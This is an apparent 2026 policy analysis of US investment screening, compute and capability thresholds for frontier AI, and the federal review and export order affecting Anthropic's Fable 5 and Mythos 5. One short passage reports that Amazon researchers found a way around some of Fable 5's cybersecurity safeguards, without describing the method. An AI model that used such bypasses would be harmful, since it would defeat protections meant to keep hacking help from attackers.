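- A company in Shanghai has trained a model with 3 × 10^24 operations, mostly on DNA and protein sequences. The fund may not invest. If the company had used ordinary text, a notice would have been enough.
- A company in Hangzhou has built camera software with only 10^21 operations, a hundredth of the lowest threshold. It intends the software for police who want to follow everyone in a district. The fund may not invest, because the system is for mass surveillance.

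In each case the fund needs facts that only the company has. Developers usually keep their training compute secret, and the fund cannot measure it from outside. If the Shenzhen company gave a false figure, the fund's liability would depend on whether the fund had asked sensible questions and had reason to doubt the answers.

### Benchmark's investment in Manus

In 2025 Treasury examined an investment by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, in Manus, a Chinese start-up that sells an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user). Manus had moved its legal home to Singapore. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, Treasury struggled to justify its review after the move.

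Under Part 850, Benchmark had to decide for itself whether Manus was still Chinese, based on where it did its main business and who owned it. Benchmark also had to decide whether Manus had developed a covered AI system. Manus built its agent largely on other companies' models. The definition of an AI system, reproduced on the trade-law site CustomsMobile, includes software that runs "in whole or in part" on an AI model, so the agent probably qualified as one. It is less clear whether a company that builds on someone else's model must count the operations used to train that model. The rules exempt fine-tuning for a company's own internal, non-commercial use, but Manus was selling its product.

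An investor who is unsure whether to file with CFIUS can file and wait for the answer. Benchmark had no comparable way to get a binding decision before it paid, and it had an obvious interest in reading the rules in a way that allowed the deal. The case shows that self-assessment is weak when the answer depends on a disputed definition or on a fact that the company can change by moving its headquarters, although a single case cannot show how often investors misjudge.

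AI developers would face similar questions. A small company that fine-tuned a published model could argue that it had not developed a frontier model, and under self-assessment nobody would examine that argument until after the release.

### The 2025 law and Treasury's proposal

The outbound rules originally rested on an executive order, which a later President could have revoked. On December 18, 2025, Congress gave them a statutory basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. According to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025), the act extends the program to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to Venezuela for as long as Nicolás Maduro's government lasted. It adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the covered technologies and lets the Treasury Secretary set the technical thresholds.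 The law lapses after seven years unless Congress renews it, according to the news article *COINS Act* (2026).

The act also responds to the problem that Benchmark faced. Latham & Watkins' *Congress Enacts Changes to Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025) reports that Treasury must create a process for investors to ask confidentially whether a proposed deal falls under the rules. Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) predicts that the guidance will be narrow. Congress authorized up to $150 million for the program, but Treasury requested less than $10 million and seven new employees, so the office may not be able to answer many questions quickly.

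On October 22, 2026, Treasury proposed implementing rules that would ban American investment in any covered company that develops a "super intelligence system". Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, explain that "superintelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Rhodium Group read the definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots and drones. All three of the venture fund's deals would be illegal.

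The proposal would also make it harder for a company to escape the rules by moving. A company would be covered if a Chinese person could direct its management by contract or other means, and its main place of business would include the place where it mainly operates. The proposed rules would exempt deals of $50,000 or less and many stock purchases.

None of this is in force yet. Treasury is taking comments until December 7, 2026, and Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* gives March 13, 2027, as the deadline for the final version. Until then, investors must follow the 2024 rules, including the thresholds for computing power.

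Rhodium Group explains the flat ban by saying that AI is advancing too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models. Treasury could avoid that problem by treating all models alike, because the government sees little to lose if Americans invest in no Chinese AI at all. But a law on American model releases has to let most models through, so it needs a way to tell which ones are dangerous.

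### How compute thresholds age

Better training methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into one scale of ability and estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

At that rate, the 2024 outbound thresholds became much less effective within two years. A model that needed 10^25 operations to train in October 2024 would have needed about 1.7 × 10^24 a year later and 2.8 × 10^23 by October 2026. A Chinese company could have trained it at that point without triggering the ban, although its American investors would still have had to notify Treasury. By about the middle of 2027, the model would fall below the notice threshold too. Rulemaking is slow by comparison. During the 450 days that Congress gave Treasury to write new rules, the computing power needed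 for a given ability would fall about ninefold.

Anthropic's chief science officer reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The senators' 2024 framework used 10^26 as its threshold, so it would not have covered those models when they were released.

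However, a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that "most" allows for the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to be above 10^26. If they are, the threshold would still cover the models that worry officials most, at least for now.

Thresholds also depend on which compute regulators count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pre-training, the first and longest stage, used to take 90 to 99 percent of all training compute. Developers now get much of their improvement from later training and from synthetic data, which an older model generates to train a newer one. Distillation, in which a small model is trained on a large one's answers, can produce a capable model from a modest training run. A law that counts only the final run would leave out the compute used to train the large model.

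Experts disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warning that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. Its advice is more credible because McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, since the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

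Other researchers worry that fixed compute thresholds will cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either handle many models or raise their thresholds.

Those who want to lower the compute threshold and those who want to raise it can both be right, because they have different aims. The threshold must fall as training becomes more efficient if it is meant to catch every model that can help someone build a weapon, but it must rise as everyone's computers improve if it is meant to cover only the few most advanced developers. A single threshold set in statute therefore cannot serve both aims for long.

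Compute works better as a first filter than as the basis for a final decision. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use it this way to find models that deserve closer examination, and should update the threshold and combine it with other measures. Compute is also the only measure available before training starts. An outdated threshold causes unnecessary testing or misses some models, but it does not by itself approve or ban any model.

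### What a published capability threshold would need

The alternative is to base the threshold on what a model can do. Developers could plan around such a threshold only if they could read it, and they cannot read the one under Executive Order 14409 because it is classified.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed one candidate measure, perplexity or pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls it a good candidate for tracking progress and quotes an employee of the evaluator METR who considers it much better than compute alone because it reflects efficiency gains. But Kaplan objects to using loss as a legal limit because it does not measure reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems,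 and because developers could game it. A limit on loss would also push developers to do more of this later training.

Loss has a second weakness as a legal threshold: it measures general ability, whereas the government mostly worries about specific dangers. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how much they help someone grow a virus if one developer had removed the relevant papers from its training data. A legal threshold would therefore need a separate test for each listed danger.

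The law would also have to specify how to run each test, because scores depend on the tools and time a model gets. Evaluators should publish the procedure, the passing level and some sample questions, but keep the real questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. Ho and colleagues report that most tests become too easy within months or years. Their method of putting old and new tests on one scale could help regulators replace a test without accidentally changing the standard.

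Chance can also put a model on the wrong side of a fixed limit. Suppose the law bans open release of any model that succeeds in more than 20 percent of simulated break-ins, and a model succeeds in 9 out of 50, or 18 percent. The standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 25 percent. With 500 attempts, the standard error would fall below 2 points. A good rule would state the number of attempts and require the model to score below the limit by a safe margin.

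All this would make the rule longer and more technical than Part 850, but a developer could still apply it before spending months on a product.

### What rules and committees each do better

Fixed rules work best when there are many similar cases. An investor who wants to buy into a Chinese laundry company knows that the outbound rules do not apply. A fund with a clear case can finish its inquiry and close the deal the same week, while a CFIUS case that goes to investigation typically takes about three months. Rules also cost the government little because private lawyers do most of the work, but this shifts the cost to the private sector. Jason Chipman, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale, told Wiseman and Tang that the new outbound rule "will require more substantial compliance programs".

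Even fixed rules are less predictable in cases their drafters did not foresee. Treasury has published answers to more than 50 frequently asked questions about Part 850, and the Manus deal depended on the answers to questions that the rule's text had not settled.

Committees handle evasion better than fixed rules do, provided they hear about the case. A company that knows a ban starts at 10^25 operations can avoid it by stopping training at 9.9 × 10^24. A committee could assess what the model can do, regardless of how much computation was used to train it. It could also consider combinations that no single rule covers, such as a model with a middling biology score whose developer plans to connect it to an automated laboratory. But a committee may judge a new technology badly. Kilcrease (2023), in *The Role of Investment Security in Addressing China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, told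 a congressional commission that CFIUS struggles to explain the risks of emerging technologies whose uses are not yet known.

Fixed rules give officials fewer chances to favor a friend or punish a critic, because two investors in the same situation get the same answer. Favoritism is still possible, though. Skadden notes that the President can exempt activities in the national interest, and whoever writes a list chooses which companies to include. Still, a biased exemption from a public rule is easier to notice than a lenient decision in a confidential case.

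The greatest difference for AI is that some mistakes can't be reversed. If a fund wrongly invests $8 million in a Chinese company, Treasury can fine the fund and make it sell its stake. The company may keep some knowledge and contacts, but the damage from one deal is limited. If a developer wrongly decides that its model is safe and publishes the weights, a fine will not recover them, and a start-up with ten employees may be unable to pay it. Self-assessment backed by penalties is therefore reasonable for hosted models, which the developer can withdraw, but unsuitable for open-weight models that are close to being dangerous.

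### Why Congress did not create an outbound committee

Congress considered case-by-case review for outbound investment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*, legislators have made proposals on the subject since 2016. The best known, the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act of 2021 (nicknamed "reverse CFIUS"), would have created a committee to examine outbound deals. The House included a version in its 2022 competition bill, but the final law left it out. In 2023 the Senate voted for a weaker plan that required only notices, and Congress dropped that too. The 2025 act adopted notices and bans but created no committee.

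Congress never gave a single official reason. Business groups had objected that the 2021 bill was too broad and would hold up ordinary deals, and some members of Congress preferred sanctions on named Chinese companies. Kilcrease made a more practical argument in testimony, recommending that the government start with notices and clear bans so that it could learn about the deals and build up staff, and add a screening process later, beginning with semiconductors. American companies held $118 billion of direct investment in China in 2021, and a new committee would have had to sort through new investments on top of that before it knew what to look for.

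The government also views the investments covered by the two programs differently. The United States wants foreign investment, so CFIUS has to separate harmless buyers from dangerous ones. Under the outbound program, the government already believes that any American money in a Chinese military AI company does harm, so studying each deal adds little. The same reasoning supports a fixed rule for some AI releases. If a model reliably helps untrained people make a nerve agent, officials do not need a case-by-case review to decide whether its weights should be public. Most frontier models are harder to classify, and for them the details matter.

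### Bright lines with review in between

Existing systems mix the two methods. CFIUS has fixed tests for mandatory filing, and the outbound program now has waivers and confidential advice. A third example is Treasury's pilot program for known investors, the subject of its *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026).

A mixed system for frontier models could require any developer that used more than 10^25 operations to run the specified tests. This threshold would determine only who must test, so an error in it would do limited harm. If the model scored below a published lower line on every test, the developer could release it in any form after sending the results to the government. If it scored above an upper line on a listed danger, the developer could not publish the weights without a presidential waiver. A committee would review the cases in between,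 along with hosted release of the most capable models.

The workload would probably be manageable. If 103 to 306 models passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, as Kumar and Manning forecast, and one in ten needed a full review, the committee would have between 10 and 31 cases over several years. The share could be much higher, since nobody has yet decided what would trigger a full review. The duty to test would also have to cover small developers who fine-tuned a model for a listed dangerous use.

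Developers would have an incentive to aim just below the lower line, as they would under any fixed rule. The committee could discourage this if it had the power to review a model that met the letter of the rule but raised a specific new danger. Using that power freely would destroy the predictability that made the lines worthwhile. To limit its use, Congress could require the committee to act within a few days of receiving the results and to name the danger in writing.

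The thresholds should expire. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a compute threshold is badly out of date after twelve months, and a test of ability may be too easy by then. Congress could let each threshold lapse after a year unless the responsible agency renewed or replaced it, with a short extension to prevent a gap if the agency was late. The committee's decisions would help the agency update the rules. If the committee had approved the last eight models of a certain kind on the same conditions, the agency could turn those conditions into a rule and end case-by-case review of such models.

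## What CFIUS can already review in the AI industry

CFIUS can review much of the foreign investment in American AI companies, but it has no power over the models they make. If a foreign fund buys a large stake in a developer, the committee can ask who is able to copy the model weights and can set conditions on the deal. It cannot review the developer's decision to publish those weights, because publishing them is not a foreign investment.

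### When a stake in an AI company is covered

Any deal that could give a foreign person control of an American business is a covered transaction, whatever the business does. The U.S. Code defines control as the direct or indirect power to decide important matters affecting a company, even if the holder never uses it. The definition sets no minimum shareholding. A fund with 20 percent of a developer's shares and a contractual right to choose its chief executive could have control, while a fund with 30 percent but without such a right might not.

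CFIUS can review a smaller stake, like the European fund's 9 percent, only if it brings a board seat, technical access or a say in certain decisions. Congress gave CFIUS authority over such stakes in 2018, partly because of a Pentagon report. According to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), the report warned that China was getting around CFIUS by buying minority stakes in start-ups working on AI and other new technologies.

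The company must also work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. This requirement affects the main kinds of AI company differently:

- A designer of advanced chips will usually meet it, because its products are likely to be on an export-control list.
- A model developer may not have any critical technology. Congress defined the term through lists of controlled weapons, exports, nuclear items and dangerous pathogens, and AI is not on its list by name. But a developer that stores the private conversations of millions of Americans could qualify because of the data.
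- A data center qualifies if it is a type of infrastructure that Treasury's regulations cover, or if it holds sensitive data. The committee can also review a foreign company's lease of land close to a military base, even if the site is an empty field.

Foreign investors can stay outside these rules by investing through an American venture fund. A Gulf investor may even sit on the fund's advisory committee, as long as an American manager makes the decisions and the investor has no control over the fund or access to the start-ups' secret technical information. Reports on a start-up's financial performance do not count as technical information.

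A foreign company can also gain control by buying a business's assets instead of its shares, as HieFo did with EMCORE's chip business. The rule for smaller stakes is narrower because Section 721 defines an investment as the acquisition of an equity interest, including a contingent one. A loan the lender can convert into shares may therefore count, but an ordinary purchase of chips or computing time does not.

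### The 2022 order on AI

In September 2022 President Biden signed Executive Order 14083, which told CFIUS to consider how a deal might affect American leadership in AI and several other technologies. This instruction added nothing to the lists in Section 721, so it did not bring every minority stake in an AI company within the committee's reach. Bullock and colleagues overstate the order's legal effect when they write that it identified AI as a "critical technology" under FIRRMA.

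The government could do that by putting a type of model under export control, and the Treasury Secretary can recommend technologies to control. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against foreign use of Anthropic's models probably doesn't qualify, since it applied to one company's products.

The 2022 order matters once a deal is before the committee. If a foreign company wanted to buy a start-up with an unusually efficient training method, officials would have reason to ask whether a rival country would benefit, even if no export rule covered the method.

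Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who leads CFIUS's work, told a conference in June 2026 that AI is hard to treat as a separate technology because companies are adding it to almost every product (MLex, 2026). His staff ask, for example, whether a biotechnology company trained its models on personal data, or what AI could do when combined with hypersonic weapons. They also look at data centers. Mark Skerry, a lawyer who advises companies on CFIUS, said that AI agents get the most scrutiny and that officials will want to know how AI chooses what people see on social media.

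The law firm Kirkland & Ellis expects advanced chips, data centers and their power supply to attract disproportionate attention from CFIUS in 2026. Such expectations are hard to check against the caseload. CFIUS reviewed 166 transactions involving critical technology companies in 2025, but that category is based on export control lists and does not count AI separately.

### What falls outside

Some of the most important events in the AI industry involve no foreign investment, or none with the necessary rights.

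| Event | Example | Why CFIUS cannot review it | Other law that might apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic merger | SpaceX and xAI merge in February 2026 | Both companies are American | Antitrust law |
| Partnership between American companies | Microsoft invests in OpenAI and supplies it with computing power | There is no foreign investor | Antitrust law |
| Passive holding | A Qatari fund buys 0.5 percent of a listed developer, with no special rights | The fund gets no control, board seat, technical access or say in decisions | Usually none |
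| Cloud contract | An Emirati company rents chips in a Texas data center | Nobody buys a business or a stake in one | Export controls, to a limited extent |
| Model release | Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public | Nobody is investing | Export controls |

A domestic merger can still change what foreign shareholders own. HUMAIN, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before xAI merged with SpaceX, and called itself a "significant" minority shareholder. Hancock (2026), in *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*, reports that HUMAIN's stake then became shares in SpaceX, a major military contractor. CFIUS could have reviewed the exchange if it gave HUMAIN a new board seat or new technical access, but not if it only swapped passive shares.

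CFIUS also cannot review American companies' projects abroad. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are working with the Emirati company G42 on a data center campus in Abu Dhabi that will cost about $30 billion. Hancock reports that the campus will eventually supply up to five gigawatts of computing power. No American business is being sold, so the government's main control over the project is its power to license chip exports.

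### G42 and Cerebras

The best-documented CFIUS case in AI involves Cerebras, a California company that makes very large AI chips. In 2021, G42 bought 1 percent of Cerebras through an affiliate for $40 million, and it later agreed to buy another $335 million of shares. The two companies voluntarily notified CFIUS, and Cerebras disclosed the filing in September 2024 as it prepared to go public.

The committee was concerned about G42's past ties to the Chinese technology company Huawei, according to EnterpriseAM, even though G42 had agreed to cut those ties and sell its Chinese investments. The companies then changed the terms to give G42 non-voting shares. They argued that the deal no longer needed a review and that they could withdraw their notice.

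Despite the change, the review was still holding up Cerebras's listing in March 2025, according to CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025), which cited sources who would not be named because the process is confidential. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras Systems faces delays in IPO as CFIUS review remains unresolved* (2025), one cause was that the new administration had not yet filled key posts, which had little to do with the deal itself.

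On March 31, 2025, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee write that CFIUS approved the investment, while the company's account suggests that it restructured the deal to avoid needing approval. Both could be partly right, because parties can withdraw a notice only with CFIUS's consent, and Cerebras may have been announcing that consent rather than a clearance. Without a published decision, outsiders cannot tell whether the deal received safe harbor or whether CFIUS set any conditions.

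G42 probably had more influence over Cerebras as a customer than through its voting rights. Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025) notes that G42 supplied more than 80 percent of Cerebras's revenue. A customer that large can influence which chips a company designs and where it builds, even if it owns no shares. CFIUS can require the parties to submit side agreements with their notice, so it could have examined the sales contracts while reviewing the share purchase. If G42 had been only a customer, CFIUS would have had no case in which to request those contracts.

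Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) reports that by December 2025 Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor, although G42 was still its biggest customer. This apparently left no G42 stake for CFIUS to review, and CFIUS could not review the commercial relationship.

Some non-voting shares can also become voting shares. In its later prospectus, Cerebras (2026) describes a class of non-voting stock that converts one-for-one into voting stock. If a foreign holder gained control by converting such shares, CFIUS could treat the conversion as a new covered transaction.

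### Gulf money in the frontier developers

Gulf states have since bought into three of the leading American developers.

| Investor | Country | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| MGX | United Arab Emirates | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Anthropic, xAI |
| HUMAIN | Saudi Arabia | xAI |
| Kingdom Holding | Saudi Arabia | xAI |
| Oman Investment Authority | Oman | xAI |

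MGX has the widest holdings and close links to the UAE government. G42 and an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund launched it in 2024, and the UAE's national security adviser chairs its board, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). MGX co-led Anthropic's funding round in February 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reported. In May it joined another round, which raised $65 billion and valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

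At that valuation, $1 billion buys about 0.1 percent of the company. Even a very large investment could therefore leave a government-backed fund far below a 10 percent voting interest, and Congress ruled out mandatory filing for such investors below that level. CFIUS's authority to review these stakes depends mainly on the rights that came with them. Press accounts of the funding rounds do not describe MGX's access to technical information or mention a CFIUS decision.

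The committee's annual reports do not name individual deals, so they do not show whether MGX filed notices for its stakes. Kirkland & Ellis counts 22 notices from Emirati investors in 2023, 21 in 2024 and 18 in 2025. MGX's stakes might be among them, or its lawyers might have concluded that no filing was necessary.

Some criticism of these investments has little to do with access to secrets. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, objects that Anthropic warns against authoritarian governments leading in AI while a repressive monarchy owns part of the company. Anthropic had initially ruled out Gulf money on moral and national security grounds. CFIUS can consider only national security, and it has little basis for objecting to a passive shareholder with no access to the company's systems. Even so, a developer that expects to need billions more from such an investor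 may hesitate to offend it.

MGX's purchases of hardware companies are more likely to have needed review. In September 2025 it joined the American firm Silver Lake in buying 51 percent of Altera, according to Bloomberg Government's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Joins Silver Lake in Deal for Intel's Altera* (2025). Altera makes programmable chips for data centers, telecommunications and robots. The next month MGX joined a group that agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion, The National (2026) reports. The Altera purchase closed, so CFIUS allowed the purchase if it reviewed it. The public accounts do not mention a review or any conditions.

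Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the Emirati company G42 in 2024 was outbound, so it was not an ordinary CFIUS case. The later outbound rules would not have covered it either, because they apply only to China. The companies instead gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security and the responsible use of AI. NBC Miami notes that a leading Republican critic of G42's links to China had earlier welcomed the company's move to reduce its Chinese investments.

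These assurances resemble a mitigation agreement, but Section 721 did not require them, and its penalties and monitoring rules do not automatically apply. They show that the government can obtain security conditions on an AI partnership without a CFIUS case. Both companies probably agreed because they needed the government's goodwill, especially for exports of advanced chips to the Emirates. A company that needed no export license would have had less reason to agree.

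### Whether CFIUS is still a weak tool for overseeing models

In July 2024, Bullock and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, surveyed existing laws that the government might use to track or license AI hardware and the creation and release of AI models. They placed CFIUS among the "somewhat less promising" options, below export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and other parts of the Defense Production Act.

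They reasoned that CFIUS in effect licenses foreign investment in AI companies. It can therefore help keep American technology from moving to countries where the United States could not oversee it. They saw some use for CFIUS in tracking or licensing hardware and the creation of models, but they did not list overseeing the release of models among its possible uses.

Section 721 lets CFIUS review a non-controlling foreign investment in a critical technology business only if the investment gives the investor one of the specified rights. The paper quotes a law firm's summary under which CFIUS can review "any" such investment, which, if anything, overstates the committee's reach.

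Events in 2026 mostly support their ranking. In June the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) describes this as the second federal blacklisting of Anthropic that year, after one in March over national security concerns. A foreign government's fund already owned part of Anthropic both times, but CFIUS played no public role in either action.

Gulf investment has given CFIUS a possible source of influence that mattered less in 2024. If MGX wanted a board seat at an American developer, CFIUS could require the developer to limit access to its weights, report attempted thefts and admit inspectors. Those conditions would improve the developer's security without a new law.

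But this would be a poor substitute for general oversight. The conditions would have to address risks from the investment, so the committee could not use a board seat to justify testing whether a model helps people make weapons. A developer could also avoid the conditions by refusing to give foreign investors any special rights. Two companies with equally dangerous models would then have different duties because of who owned their shares. The 2024 finding still holds for the release of models, though CFIUS may now be able to do more to secure their weights.

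### Proposals to cover partnerships, computing power and licenses

Congress has considered letting CFIUS review technology deals that involve no investment in an American company. The original FIRRMA bill, which Senator John Cornyn introduced in November 2017, would have covered some arrangements, such as joint ventures abroad, in which an American critical technology company gave a foreign company both intellectual property and technical support. IBM and other technology companies objected that this would put ordinary international business under review. Congress dropped the provision and strengthened export controls on emerging technologies instead.

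An AI version of CFIUS could cover a foreign company's license to use a developer's weights, a partnership that gives it early access to unreleased models, or a very large contract for computing power. The argument for covering these deals is that a company can gain influence without owning anything. G42 could have hurt Cerebras more by canceling its orders than by voting its shares. A foreign cloud company that hosted a developer's training runs could delay the next model or try to copy the weights without a seat on the board.

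The overlap with export controls is a serious objection. If a developer wants to send its weights to a company in Abu Dhabi, the main question is whether that company should have them. Commerce can already decide that by requiring a license, and it can require one for every recipient in a country instead of waiting for particular deals. Congress has also considered using export controls for rented computing power. In September 2024 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have let Commerce restrict foreign customers' use of controlled chips over the internet.

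Export controls are less suited to addressing a seller's dependence on a foreign customer. A license officer asks what technology the customer will receive, but would not normally ask whether the seller could survive losing that customer, or what the customer might demand in return for staying. A CFIUS-style review could address those questions.

CFIUS would struggle to review every foreign contract, because a single large cloud company may have thousands of foreign customers, far more than the filings CFIUS handles in a year. Congress could limit review to contracts that let a foreign company hold or copy a frontier model's weights, or that supply more than half of the revenue of a frontier developer or advanced chip designer. The revenue test would have covered G42's purchases from Cerebras and would leave out almost every ordinary customer. It would also discourage some young companies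 from accepting their first big foreign order, which they might need to stay in business.

None of these changes would let CFIUS review a partnership between two American companies. To allow that, Congress would have to drop the requirement for a foreign party, and the process would no longer be foreign investment review.

### Effects on investment in start-ups

The cost of a wider review depends partly on whether FIRRMA drove investors away from technology start-ups. The number of CFIUS filings is only weak evidence of this. Kirkland & Ellis report 440 filings in 2022, 342 in 2023, 325 in 2024 and 347 in 2025. The fall in 2023 came several years after FIRRMA, when high interest rates were reducing deal-making generally.

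The figures for critical technology companies also show no consistent decline in foreign investment. Chinese buyers accounted for eight such transactions in 2025, half as many as in 2024 but about the same as in 2022 and 2023. Transactions by Israeli buyers rose from four in 2023 to 15 in 2025. These figures include mature companies as well as start-ups, and they omit investors who stayed away or gave up a board seat to avoid having to file. FIRRMA could therefore have changed the terms of foreign investment without much changing the amount.

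A better test would compare start-ups that have export-controlled technology with similar start-ups that do not, before and after 2018. Researchers would have to check whether American investors replaced any foreign money the first group lost. Even then, they would need to separate FIRRMA's effect from that of China's own limits on outward investment, which tightened at about the same time.

In 2025, while its listing was delayed, Cerebras raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $8.1 billion, about twice its value in 2021. But it was selling AI chips during a boom, and a start-up with six months of cash might not have survived the same delay.

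## The federal review of frontier models begun in 2026

In 2026 the federal government began reviewing frontier models through a voluntary process that President Trump created by executive order. The Commerce Department separately used export controls to restrict two models that Anthropic had already released. Neither action involved CFIUS or a new law.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the federal review to April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. White House officials then argued for weeks over how to respond. In May they scrapped a draft order that proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The President signed the milder Executive Order 14409 on June 2.

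### What section 3 of the order provides

The order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security 60 days to design the review. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the Commerce Department. Commerce therefore only advised on the design, even though it houses CAISI.

The process has three steps, all optional for the developer:

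1. The developer asks whether a model under development is a covered frontier model. The NSA Director decides, using the classified benchmark.
2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

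The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, not from its public release, as press accounts often suggest. It sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. A bank or power company could use that time to find and repair flaws in its own software. Section 2, which has a similar purpose, directs Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

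The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be a covered frontier model under the order.

The last clause of section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. This clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves any powers that agencies have under other laws, and Commerce used one of those powers ten days later.

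### The export-control order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for trusted organizations. On June 12, the Commerce Department issued an order against foreign use of the models, which led Anthropic to shut off both for everyone. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and it was the first time the government had used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market.

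The government had still not publicly explained its concern by late June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic considers the danger small, because several weaker models, including some from other companies, could do everything Amazon's report described. It also says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and found them very strong.

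Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, and the government has not published test results that would confirm or contradict it. The Defense Department's rule for CFIUS cases counts only the new risk that a deal creates. If the account is right, the order would be hard to justify under that rule, because attackers could have got the same help elsewhere. But officials may not have known that on June 12, since Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence.

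On June 26 the government allowed a group of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had added a filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

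The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the leading testers of frontier models, was evaluating both models and lost access to them because of the order, an effect that officials probably did not want.

### Whether hosted access is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 defines an export, broadly, as sending an item out of the United States or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. Someone who uses Fable 5 through an app receives only the model's answers, not its weights or code. According to a one-line summary in Backlist's *BIS's legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access*, Commerce treats access to the model as something that needs an individual export license.

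Two arguments for Commerce's position are plausible. First, a model's answer to a foreign user can contain technical information that an American engineer could not lawfully email to that person. Second, using a model gives a foreign user much of the benefit of owning a copy.

The argument from technical information seems too narrow to support the June order. It could justify controls on answers that contain such information, but most answers don't, and the order covered a Canadian programmer's routine work as well as a spy's. The argument from benefit is too broad, since it would turn many online services into exports. In 2024 the House voted for the Remote Access Security Act, on foreign use of chips over the internet, which suggests that the bill's supporters doubted whether existing law covered such use. That is only indirect evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm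 a power that an agency may already have.

One lawsuit could have tested the question. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, built its platform on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. On June 23 it sued the government in federal court in Washington and asked a judge to cancel the order. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and the law on emergency economic powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

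Legion dropped the case after the government restored access. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, mentions no ruling in its notice *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court probably never ruled on the export question. Shutzer, one of the firm's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

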